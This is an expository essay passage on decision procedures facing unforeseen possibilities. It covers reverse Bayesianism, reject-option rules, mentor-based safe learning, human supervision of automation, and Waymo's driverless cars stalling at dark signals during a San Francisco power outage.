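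Another argument requires a person's prior to be a weighted average of the beliefs she might adopt later. This rules out very little, because she can balance a bizarre reaction to one discovery with an equally bizarre reaction to another. A third argument supports keeping the old probabilities after a refinement, but only if she still accepts them as a guide. After an expansion, it supports no definite conclusion, because the old states no longer cover all the possibilities.

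However, Pettigrew gives a reason to change something after an expansion. Someone who gives one third to each of Jan's three possible positions will pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that return £3 if correct. She breaks even if Jan holds one of the three positions and loses £3 if Jan turns out to be a leftist instead. The clinic's designer would likewise risk a loss with no possible gain if she kept 0.9 and 0.1 after learning of the side effect. She must therefore lower those probabilities, but the argument doesn't determine by how much or whether to lower them in proportion.

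Pettigrew's example is most convincing where the old probabilities came from ignorance. The thirds reflected only the number of positions on the list, so a longer list is a good reason to replace them. The clinic's 9 to 1 ratio came from counting patients, and if the count was accurate, discovering a third cause does not change how many of them had an ulcer or cancer. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore much more plausible for priors based on data than for priors that divide probability evenly among the possibilities the designer happened to list.

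Even a slight doubt about the prior can change the ratios in some models. Schipper's 2025 note describes a person who weighs several priors and acts on the one she considers most probable. In the clinic, the designer might have 90 percent confidence in her own 9 to 1 ratio and 10 percent in a ratio of 8 to 2 from another hospital. She then learns of a new possibility and has to extend both priors to include it. If she can think of ten equally plausible ways to extend her own prior, each gets 9 percent. If there is only one plausible way to extend the other hospital's, it keeps its 10 percent and becomes the most probable candidate. She switches to 8 to 2, although she has applied reverse Bayesianism at every step.

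Schipper shows that this can happen however small the initial doubt is. The result depends on choosing a single winner. If the decision maker averaged over all the candidates instead, the ten versions of her own prior would together still carry 90 percent of the weight. But the example shows that a program that selects its best model can abandon a good one simply because there are many ways to extend it. Schipper presents the method as a generalization of reverse Bayesianism that may suit discoveries drastic enough to make people reconsider their priors.

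### Evidence nobody had planned for

A discovery often comes with evidence about it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) describes a patient who knows that he has one of three diseases, A, B or C. He gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each. His doctor calls to say that researchers have found two variants of C, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2. The patient could not have planned for this news, because he did not know that C had variants.

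Under Piermont's rule, "extended Bayesianism", the patient first splits the probability of C between its variants and then applies Bayes' rule. If he splits it equally, C1 and C2 get 1/8 each. Ruling out C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing the remaining probabilities by this total gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

The split is up to him. If nearly all cases of C are C2, the probability of C falls almost to zero and that of A rises to about 2/3. If C2 is very rare, the probabilities hardly change. However he splits C, A stays twice as probable as B, because the news rules out no part of either. In general, the ratio between the probabilities of two old events can change only if the evidence rules out part of at least one of them. If it rules out part of only one, that event can only become less probable relative to the other.

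These restrictions do not apply to some discoveries. Suppose a laboratory finds an unknown protein in a patient's blood, and both ulcer and cancer patients may or may not have it. The evidence then does not fully contain any of the old possibilities. Piermont shows that the probabilities of ulcer and cancer can now move to any values, except that a probability of zero must stay at zero. He compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. Someone therefore has to find out how common the protein is in each disease before the clinic can use the finding.

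### Predicting novelty from past novelty

People can sometimes estimate the chance of a new possibility from how often new ones have appeared before. Biologists do this when they estimate how likely it is that the next animal they catch will belong to an unknown species. Schipper has adapted their methods to decision theory in his work on predicting the unpredictable. For example, a person can estimate the probability that the next patient will have something new without knowing what it will be.

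One such method has two parameters, α and θ. After T observations of K different kinds,

P(something new) = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

P(kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

where nⱼ is the number of times that kind j has occurred. One can picture an urn that starts with a single black ball of weight θ. Drawing the black ball stands for finding something new. The person then returns it and adds a ball of a new color with weight 1 − α and another black ball with weight α. When she draws a colored ball, she returns it with another of the same color. A high θ makes novelty more likely from the start, and a high α makes each novelty a stronger sign of more to come. With α = 0 and θ = 1, this is a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

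Suppose the clinic has seen 900 ulcers and 100 cancers. De Morgan's rule gives the next patient a 1 in 1,001 chance of having something new. With α = 0.5 and θ = 5, the chance is about 6 in 1,000. If half the patients with a new cause would show the usual findings, as with the painkiller, these figures lie on opposite sides of the 0.0022 threshold. Schipper shows how to derive the two parameters from a person's choices among bets, so they express that person's opinion about novelty rather than replace it.

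The method is more helpful once the clinic has identified some patients with the side effect, because it then gives a value for x. Under De Morgan's rule, x is 1/1,002 after one such patient, 2/1,003 after two and 3/1,004 after three. The clinic would keep operating on patients with the suspicious findings until it had identified three cases of the side effect, and would then switch to drugs. The ratio of ulcer to cancer stays at 9 to 1 throughout. Schipper proves that the two-parameter method always satisfies reverse Bayesianism, although some related methods do not.

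A person who expects to discover something new must also decide how good or bad it is likely to be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to such a person by assigning a utility to outcomes that she cannot yet describe and that may not exist. In the clinic, this would fill in the missing utilities for "something else", but they would again reflect the designer's attitude toward the unknown.

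The two-parameter method also assumes the order of the observations does not matter. This is reasonable if all the patients arrive under much the same conditions, but less so if those conditions change. Suppose the painkiller went on sale last month, and three of the clinic's last ten patients had the side effect. De Morgan's rule still gives x as 3/1,004, because it counts the thousand patients from before the drug existed. A doctor who knew about the launch would put x closer to 0.3.

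## How much help the procedure needs from a supervisor

The clinic needed a doctor's help to add the painkiller's side effect to its list. It would rather have a rule that calls in a specialist only when the procedure is likely to be wrong, because if she looked into every patient's case, the clinic would hardly need the procedure.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. A program should ask for help whenever the expected loss from deciding a case alone is at least as large as the loss from asking. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of c, the program asks when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. With two possible answers and a loss of 0.2 for asking, it decides alone only if one answer has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out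 that the exact probability doesn't matter above that threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

In the clinic, needless surgery and a missed cancer each lower utility by 0.4. Suppose getting the specialist's opinion lowers it by 0.08, a fifth of that, so the threshold is again 0.8. The model gives a patient with the usual findings a 0.69 probability of cancer. Operating on him has an expected loss of 0.31 × 0.4, or about 0.12, which is more than 0.08, so the procedure calls for the specialist's opinion.

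Now suppose a patient who takes the painkiller has one more finding, which occurs in 5 percent of ulcer patients, 20 percent of cancer patients and 50 percent of patients with the side effect. The designer still has only ulcer and cancer on her list.

| | The clinic's model | A model that includes the side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Side effect | not listed | 0.92 |
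| Expected loss from operating | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The extra finding is evidence for the side effect, but it raises the probability the procedure assigns to cancer. The expected loss then falls below the cost of asking, so the procedure chooses surgery without consulting the supervisor. With the better model, the expected loss would be more than four times the cost of asking. The right-hand column assigns both treatments the same values for a side-effect patient as for an ulcer patient.

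Lowering the penalty for asking does not solve this. With a penalty of 0.02, the procedure would ask about this patient, but two more findings of the same kind would bring the expected loss in its model below 0.003, and it would no longer ask. In the misspecified drug trial, the odds in favor of a false hypothesis reached 600 million to 1, and a program that certain will not ask at any realistic penalty.

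Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes, but not otherwise. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, under one common way of scoring predictions, the best rule for deciding when to ask depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the program's probabilities and the true ones. A program that could calculate this divergence would already have the true probabilities, and could use them instead of asking.

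Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a program to hand over a case, ambiguity and novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a case as ambiguous if the right answer is unclear for similar cases, and novel if the program had few or no similar cases in its training data. Chow's rule handles ambiguity well. Following it, the program called the specialist about the patient with the usual findings because ulcer and cancer were both plausible, and the specialist might then have discovered the painkiller by luck.

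A program needs some measure other than its own confidence to recognize novelty. *Removable Defects* (2026) cites a supporting result by Cortes and colleagues. If a program can choose only from a restricted set of decision rules, the best rule for asking for help is not a threshold on its confidence, so it needs a separate detector. But certifying from data that such a detector almost never misses a fatal case takes labeled examples of fatal cases, which nobody has for events that nobody has thought of. The number of examples needed also grows in proportion to the loss at stake.

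### When one mistake is too many

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often a program must ask for help when some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, the program sees a case and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of the payoffs.

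Most theories of learning add up the payoffs instead, and require only that the average loss per round approach zero. A clinic whose procedure has a 0.1 percent risk of a fatal mistake per patient has an excellent average payoff, 0.999, but its chance of treating 1,000 patients without a fatal mistake is only 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37 percent.

Plaut and colleagues compare the program with its mentor. Over T rounds, the regret is

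R = μ₁(mentor) × … × μ_T(mentor) − μ₁(program) × … × μ_T(program)

where μₜ is the payoff in round t of the action that each of them would take. They want two things as T grows. The regret should approach zero, so that the program is nearly as safe as the mentor. The number of questions should be sublinear in T, which means that the share of rounds in which the program asks should approach zero too.

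The program never observes the payoffs, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply them to new cases, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Using the mentor's answer for a similar case x′ is therefore almost as safe as using her answer for x itself, and L limits how quickly the risk can grow with the distance between x and x′.

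### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the number of questions is sublinear, the worst-case regret approaches 1, its highest possible value. The program is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who is certain to avoid one. This holds even if the program knows L and all the cases in advance.

The proof constructs a world in which each answer is useful for only a few cases. Suppose a million patients have readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two treatments is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk of death that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. Knowing which treatment is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe treatment in any other.

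If the program asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get one. The program has to guess in those sections, and it will be wrong for about 450,000 patients. The expected number of deaths is 450,000 / 40,000, or about 11, compared with none under the mentor. The probability that nobody dies under the program is therefore around 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of patients. The questions could cover every section if there were fewer. If there were as many sections as patients, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the total risk would stay limited.

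This is a worst case, and few real diseases change their best treatment 10,000 times along one scale. But it means that any guarantee has to assume some limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. The class "operate if the reading is above some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff leads to surgery for the lower of two readings and drugs for the higher. In the world with 10,000 sections, the dimension is 10,000, and it grows with the number of patients.

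The theorem requires a finite VC dimension and cases that do not cluster too tightly in any small region. Alternatively, the cases can be arbitrary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure based on how many mistakes an opponent who picks the cases could force. Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of questions both approach zero. It works as follows:

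1. With a small probability, the program asks the mentor regardless of the case. It then lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a candidate policy at random according to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. It looks up the nearest earlier case on record in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that case is farther away than a set distance, the program asks the mentor and records her answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

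The weights limit how many mistakes the program makes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one can add. If 100 mistakes each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, the total risk is at most 0.01. The proof shows that the product of these two limits goes to zero while the number of questions remains sublinear.

The distance check doesn't use the program's probabilities, so it can catch cases that Chow's rule misses. Under Chow's rule, the program would not ask about the patient with the unprecedented blood reading, because his probability of an ulcer stayed at 0.9. It would ask if it used a distance check that included the reading. Earlier researchers had used Bayesian inference to decide when to ask. Plaut and colleagues point out that this requires a prior that contains the true model or something close to it, which the clinic doesn't have.

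The painkiller is a harder case. If the clinic records only examination findings, a patient with the side effect looks the same as earlier cancer patients for whom the specialist chose surgery. The distance between them is zero, so the program chooses surgery too. Local generalization fails here because two patients with the same description need different treatments. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even with a simple class of policies.

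They also promise only that the program will be nearly as safe as the mentor, which is no reassurance if she would eventually cause a catastrophe herself. They suggest that it may be better not to use the program at all if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In this model, the regret compares the program with the mentor on the same cases, so it does not include any harm the program does by changing which cases come next. The pump was different because running it at full speed in gritty water could break it for good.

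*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to Markov decision processes in which some changes are permanent. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A program without further information can't tell which is which, so it can't safely try an untested action or safely ignore it.

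Some earlier definitions of regret avoid the difficulty by judging a program only on the situations it reaches. Under those definitions, a program that has entered Hell counts as successful, because all actions there are equally bad. The 2025 definition compares the total rewards the mentor and the program receive when each runs separately from the same start, so a program in Hell accumulates regret on almost every step.

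The proof has three stages, each of which builds on an algorithm for an easier problem:

- Start with an algorithm that learns the correct action after every round. Let it learn only from a random sample of rounds, in which the program asks the mentor.
- Add the distance check, so that the program follows this algorithm in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. It now avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
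- Show that a program with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. If that regret is 0.01 over 10,000 steps, the program loses at most about 100 units of reward, or 0.01 per step.

The last stage needs no change to the program. It works because one can treat a transition to a worse situation as a kind of catastrophe, and the guarantee simultaneously covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The transition probabilities must also satisfy local generalization.

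Plaut and colleagues admit that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when each situation has many dimensions (separate measurements). With n dimensions, the number grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table shows this growth without the constant factors, which can be large.

| Dimensions | Share of questions over a million decisions | Decisions until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
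| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 100 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

These figures come from an upper bound, so a real program might need far fewer questions. The bound grows fast because the program starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space with questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of past cases would help a lot. The clinic already has such records, although they describe only situations it has met before.

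They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is slow to compute and has to measure distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. In their example, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimeters, a good description of X-rays would have to treat a 3-millimeter spot and a 3.1-millimeter spot as dissimilar. The algorithm needs only the distances, not the description itself, but whoever supplies those distances must already know what makes cases different. In the clinic, that person must know that painkillers matter.

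### An expert who volunteers advice

If a program cannot tell that something is missing, somebody else may notice its poor results. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) simulated a learner that starts out unaware of most of its problem and an expert who knows all of it. Their example is a barley farmer whose crops are deformed. A neighbor explains that a fungus is the cause and that fungicide would prevent it. The farmer had never heard of either, and probably would not have discovered them by planting more barley.

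The experiments used 10 randomly generated decision problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and so about 2 million possible situations. Seven variables were actions, seven were facts the learner could observe beforehand and seven were outcomes. The learner usually started with one action and one outcome. Each problem was simulated 100 times, and in each simulation the learner received 3,000 pieces of evidence, each either a trial of its own or a message from the expert.

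The expert volunteers advice only when enough time has passed since her last advice and the learner has chosen badly in a large enough share of the trials since then. At the default tolerance, she waits more than 50 steps and speaks only if over 90 percent of the choices were suboptimal. She then tells the learner that another action would have been better in the case it has just faced. Each message can contain at most one term that is new to the learner, because the number of possible causal diagrams grows very rapidly when several variables are added at once.

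The learner can also find some gaps by itself and ask about them:

- It received advice that seems contradictory, with one action better in one case and worse in another that looks the same. It asks what was different.
- Two outcomes look the same but brought different rewards. It asks what else matters, and might hear that the farmer also cares about bad publicity.
- It cannot work out what a variable affects, so it asks for one effect.

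The contradictions prove that something is missing, but only because the simulated expert is never wrong and the reward depends entirely on the outcome. A clinician could not conclude the same from two patients with the same findings but different results, because the patients may have different listed diseases.

Innes and colleagues measured how much expected reward the learner's final policy lost per trial compared with the best policy. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The table gives the results for the problems on which the learner did best and worst.

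| Learner | Loss, best problem | Loss, worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises its list of variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Default expert | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Expert with low tolerance | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| Discards old beliefs at each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The expert's help removed most of the loss due to unawareness. The default learner also reduced its loss by keeping the relative probabilities of its old causal diagrams when it added a variable, much as reverse Bayesianism recommends. On the best problem, it lost less than half as much as a learner that started afresh.

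More advice did not produce a better final policy. The low-tolerance expert could speak after almost every mistake, and sent up to 15 times as many messages as the default expert. Her learner improved faster at first, but each message replaced a trial in which it could have earned a reward and collected data. On the best problem, its total reward was 30 percent lower. The low-tolerance expert would have looked better if Innes and colleagues had let the learner receive messages without giving up trials.

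The paper does not report the number of messages, but its rules imply rough limits. The default learner came to know about 19 variables on average, and since each message introduces at most one, it needed at least 17 messages. The supervisor waits more than 50 steps before volunteering advice, so it can volunteer fewer than 60 messages in 3,000 steps, plus its answers to the learner's questions. On the best problem, the default learner earned less than 1 percent more total reward than the learner that never revised its list. The default learner's better policy presumably came too late to make much difference within 3,000 steps.

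### Tolerance and the umbrella

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the method to repeated decisions. They proved that the learner's average loss eventually settles at or below the level the expert tolerates, whatever the learner knew at the start. While the loss is above that level, the expert's advice and answers keep revealing actions and variables the learner was missing. The proof requires an infallible expert and a problem in which every variable matters to the best policy.

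In one test, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner. It started out knowing only how to move and whether its owner had coffee. With the default expert, it quickly learned the best policy. With a more tolerant expert, it learned to deliver the coffee but never discovered that it could fetch an umbrella. Staying dry added little reward, so the robot performed well enough without the umbrella for the expert to remain silent. In a larger test, with 14 variables and 14 actions, the learner had to shape, paint and connect parts in a factory. There, the expert's tolerance had a greater effect on how fast the learner improved.

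Silence from the expert therefore doesn't mean that the model is complete. An incomplete model is harmless if the robot only gets wet, but more worrying if the remaining loss comes from rare disasters. Under the 2018 rule, which counts bad choices, the default expert would not interrupt a learner that chose well a fifth of the time, however terrible its other choices were. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, instead use the average loss, which accounts for the size of mistakes. But if one patient in 1,000 dies and the rest are treated perfectly, the average loss is only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plaut and colleagues multiply payoffs to avoid this kind of averaging.

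The learner also experiments, and in the 2018 study it chose at random in 30 percent of its trials, which no clinic could allow. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner has a mentor and never tries an action just to see what happens.

### What the supervisor has to supply

The methods divide the work between program and supervisor in different ways.

| Method | Who notices the problem | What the supervisor supplies |
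|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The program, from its own probabilities | A decision for this case |
| Asking a mentor | The program, from the distance to earlier cases | A safe action for this case |
| Advice from an expert | The expert, from poor results, or the learner, from contradictions | A better action, and the name of whatever is missing |

A mentor has the easiest task, because she only has to know what to do with the case in front of her and doesn't have to explain it. Suppose the clinic's specialist sees a patient who takes the painkiller, and she chooses drugs. Her choice is enough to treat him, but the program records only that she chose drugs for a pattern of findings that usually leads to surgery. If she chooses surgery for the next patient with the same pattern, no policy based on the findings alone can match both choices. Innes and colleagues' learner would ask what was different,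 and she could reply that the first patient took the painkiller.

Naming the missing factor therefore helps with later patients as well, but it requires more of the specialist and the program. The specialist has to know why she chose differently, which experienced people cannot always explain, and the program has to be able to use her answer. In the simulations, a learner that is told about a new variable can observe it from then on, whereas the clinic would first have to start asking patients about their medicines and recording the answers. Halpern, Rong and Saxena proved that a learner's search for missing actions may never succeed, and an expert who names those actions spares the learner that search.

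The supervisor's most demanding job is noticing the problem from outside. The simulated expert follows every trial and knows the expected reward of every action, so she can calculate how far the learner falls short. A person with that knowledge could make the decisions herself. Innes and colleagues answer that experts often can't write down in advance everything they know but can respond to a particular mistake when they see it, which is plausible for doctors. Experiments with people would have to test whether they can watch a mostly reliable program closely enough to do this.

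### When the need for help fades

The theorems of Plaut and colleagues show that requests for help become rarer if the mentor's policy stays the same and belongs to a class the program knows, and if the description of each case includes everything that matters. New cases then increasingly resemble old ones. A clinic that treats a stable population for well-understood complaints might come close to meeting these conditions, especially if a few measurements are enough to choose the treatment.

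If new kinds of cases keep arriving, the procedure will keep requesting help at the rate they arrive. For example, if one patient in 100 has a condition unlike any on record, a program that requests help with every unfamiliar case will always do so for at least 1 in 100 patients. These requests are inconvenient, but the procedure is meant to make them.

A change that leaves the descriptions familiar is more dangerous. Suppose the painkiller goes on sale after the clinic has used the program for years. Patients with the side effect look like earlier cancer patients, so the distance check doesn't flag them, and the specialist sees one only if the program happens to ask her about that patient at random. With one measurement per patient and a planned run of a million decisions, the 2025 algorithm asks at random in about 3 percent of cases, so on average about 32 patients with the side effect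 would come in before she saw one. For a planned run of 100 million decisions, the rate is 1 percent and the average is 100 patients. The algorithm asks less often the longer the clinic plans to use it, because the theorem assumes that the right treatment for a given description never changes. A clinic that expects such changes would have to keep checking a fixed share of its patients at random, so the specialist's workload would grow in proportion to the number of patients.

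## How well people supervise automated decisions

People who supervise chemical plants, aircraft and driverless taxis lose concentration, fall behind and make mistakes. The supervisors in those theorems and simulations never lost concentration or fell behind, and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial plants, describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation has made them worse at both.

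Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so after a few years of monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something is wrong, which is when the process is hardest to control.

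An operator needs to know how the process behaves so that she can invent a response to an unusual fault. People acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they learn only in a classroom. The first automated plants employed people who had once controlled the process by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants relied on old skills that the next generation of operators would not have.

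Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator has to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Watching for mistakes is no easier, since experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the clinic's procedure were wrong about one patient in 1,000 and the specialist reviewed 20 recommendations a day, she would see a mistake about once every 50 working days. An alarm can alert her, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

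If the computer makes decisions faster than the operator can and weighs more factors, she also can't check them one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, she has no clear basis for judging them, and Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

A more reliable system can leave its supervisor less prepared. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms are better prepared because they deal with faults as part of their normal work.

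Her paper is a short review, and some steps of its argument have stronger support than others. Many experiments support the limit on vigilance, while the worry about the next generation was a prediction. Some of the studies she cites also found that automation had mixed effects. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers thought the autopilot was handling the outside conditions for the pilots, whereas in an emergency it freed them to think. Automation may therefore help supervisors when it takes over routine work and leaves them to think about the problem.

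### Technicians and pilots who received a computer's advice

A supervisor who works on every case with the computer should avoid many of these difficulties, because she stays in practice and knows the situation. But the computer can still lead her to make mistakes.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program directed the diagnosis by telling the technician which test to carry out, and the technician reported the result. This arrangement depends on the program knowing enough to finish the job, but the technicians kept running into situations that its designers had not covered. Some instructions were ambiguous, and a wrong entry could put the program on the wrong diagnostic path.

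The technicians who recovered when the program went off track used their knowledge of the equipment to work out what the program's requests were meant to establish, notice when a request no longer made sense, and redirect the program. Technicians who only carried out the requests were more likely to reach a dead end. The program's designers had treated the user as a source of data, but its performance depended on users doing more than supplying data. Fox and Krause made the same observation about medical programs, whose users could disregard bad advice.

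However, a technician who follows bad advice might just be bad at the job. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, separated the effect of the design from that of the person by giving the same problems to people using different versions of a program. Thirty airline pilots thought aloud as they rerouted flights in response to problems such as storms. In the least automated version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer calculated its consequences. Another version also let the pilot set limits, for example on turbulence, and ask for the best route within them. The most automated version proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

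In one scenario, the computer proposed a poor route because its model did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received this proposal at the start were more likely to accept it than pilots who had to develop a route themselves. The first group could see the same weather and could explore other routes, but the early proposal influenced how they assessed the situation and what they compared it with. Pilots who sketched their own routes had thought about the storm before they judged any proposal.

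Both studies suggest that people recover when they have formed their own view of the problem, but a supervisor who works out every answer herself saves no labor. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. The pilots' results are better evidence than the technicians' about what causes people to follow a machine, but they come from a simulation with a few scenarios, so they do not show how often professional pilots accept bad routes in service.

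### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Modern cockpits have many automatic systems, some of which monitor or correct others. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents, tracing what each automatic system did and how that helped or hindered the crew. David Woods, who also worked on the study of technicians, lists their findings in a set of slides (Woods 2025, in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*).

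Several of the findings describe how automation can hide a problem from the people supervising it. One system may compensate for another's fault until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from. Bainbridge had warned that in industrial plants, too, automatic control can mask a developing fault until it is too large to correct. A system meant to catch failures can also miss one, which delays the crew's diagnosis, or raise a false alert that prompts the crew to do the wrong thing.

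Other findings concern the moment when the crew has to act:

- The crew may not know which system currently controls what, because a change of mode was hidden or poorly communicated.
- Many alerts at once can bury the one that matters.
- Connections between systems can spread a single failure, so that a backup fails together with the system it is supposed to back up.
- The automation may override the crew's attempts to correct the situation, or hand over control late and abruptly.
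- Faults can occur in busy phases of flight, when there is less time to diagnose them, and can speed events up further.

Rayo and colleagues also conclude that crews are central to resolving such problems, mainly by changing which systems are on and what each is doing. Woods argues that this work is hard and that crews get very little support for it. He expects the same difficulties wherever people supervise several software agents that act on one another's results. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning about "literal-minded" machines, which take the right action for the world in their model but cannot detect that the actual world is different. The clinic's program does this when it recommends surgery for a patient who takes the painkiller.

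The eighteen cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. Woods himself extends the findings from cockpits to software agents, which is plausible because the difficulties come from connected systems and short deadlines rather than from flying. If anything, pilots have an advantage over many other supervisors, because a crew watches only one aircraft.

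### When every unit asks at once

An organization with many automated units usually shares a few supervisors among them. Suppose there are 500 units, each of which asks for three minutes of help every 100 hours on average. That makes five requests an hour, or 15 minutes of work, so a single supervisor is busy only a quarter of the time. (These numbers are an illustration.)

She can answer 20 requests an hour. If the units ask independently, the chance of more than 20 requests arriving in a given hour is about 1 in 12 million. A manager who looked at past records would conclude that one supervisor was more than enough.

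Now a shared event, such as a storm, makes every unit send a request once every half hour. The resulting 1,000 requests an hour take 3,000 minutes to handle, which is full-time work for 50 people, even though each request is as easy as before. The manager's calculation failed because it assumed that requests were independent. It was itself a small classical decision procedure, and it left out the state in which one event affects every unit.

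If units stop while they wait for help, delays leave more of them stopped, which limits new requests because a stopped unit doesn't send another. The table gives approximate figures once the numbers have settled, based on a unit working for an average of half an hour between requests.

| Supervisors | Units working | Units stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 490 | about 24 hours |
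| 10 | 100 | 400 | 2 hours |
| 25 | 250 | 250 | 30 minutes |
| 50 | about 450 | about 50 | just over 3 minutes |

Even with ten times the usual staff, four fifths of the units would remain stopped. The theorems about asking a mentor do not address this problem, because they limit the total number of questions over a long run, not how many arrive at once.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but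 the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first few hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests from the cars rose well above normal, and responses slowed. Cars waited at dark intersections until somebody answered. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

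The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulators' definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. The company points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for help at a dark signal.

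Stopping was a cautious choice for one car but a bad one when hundreds did it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Some of the cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

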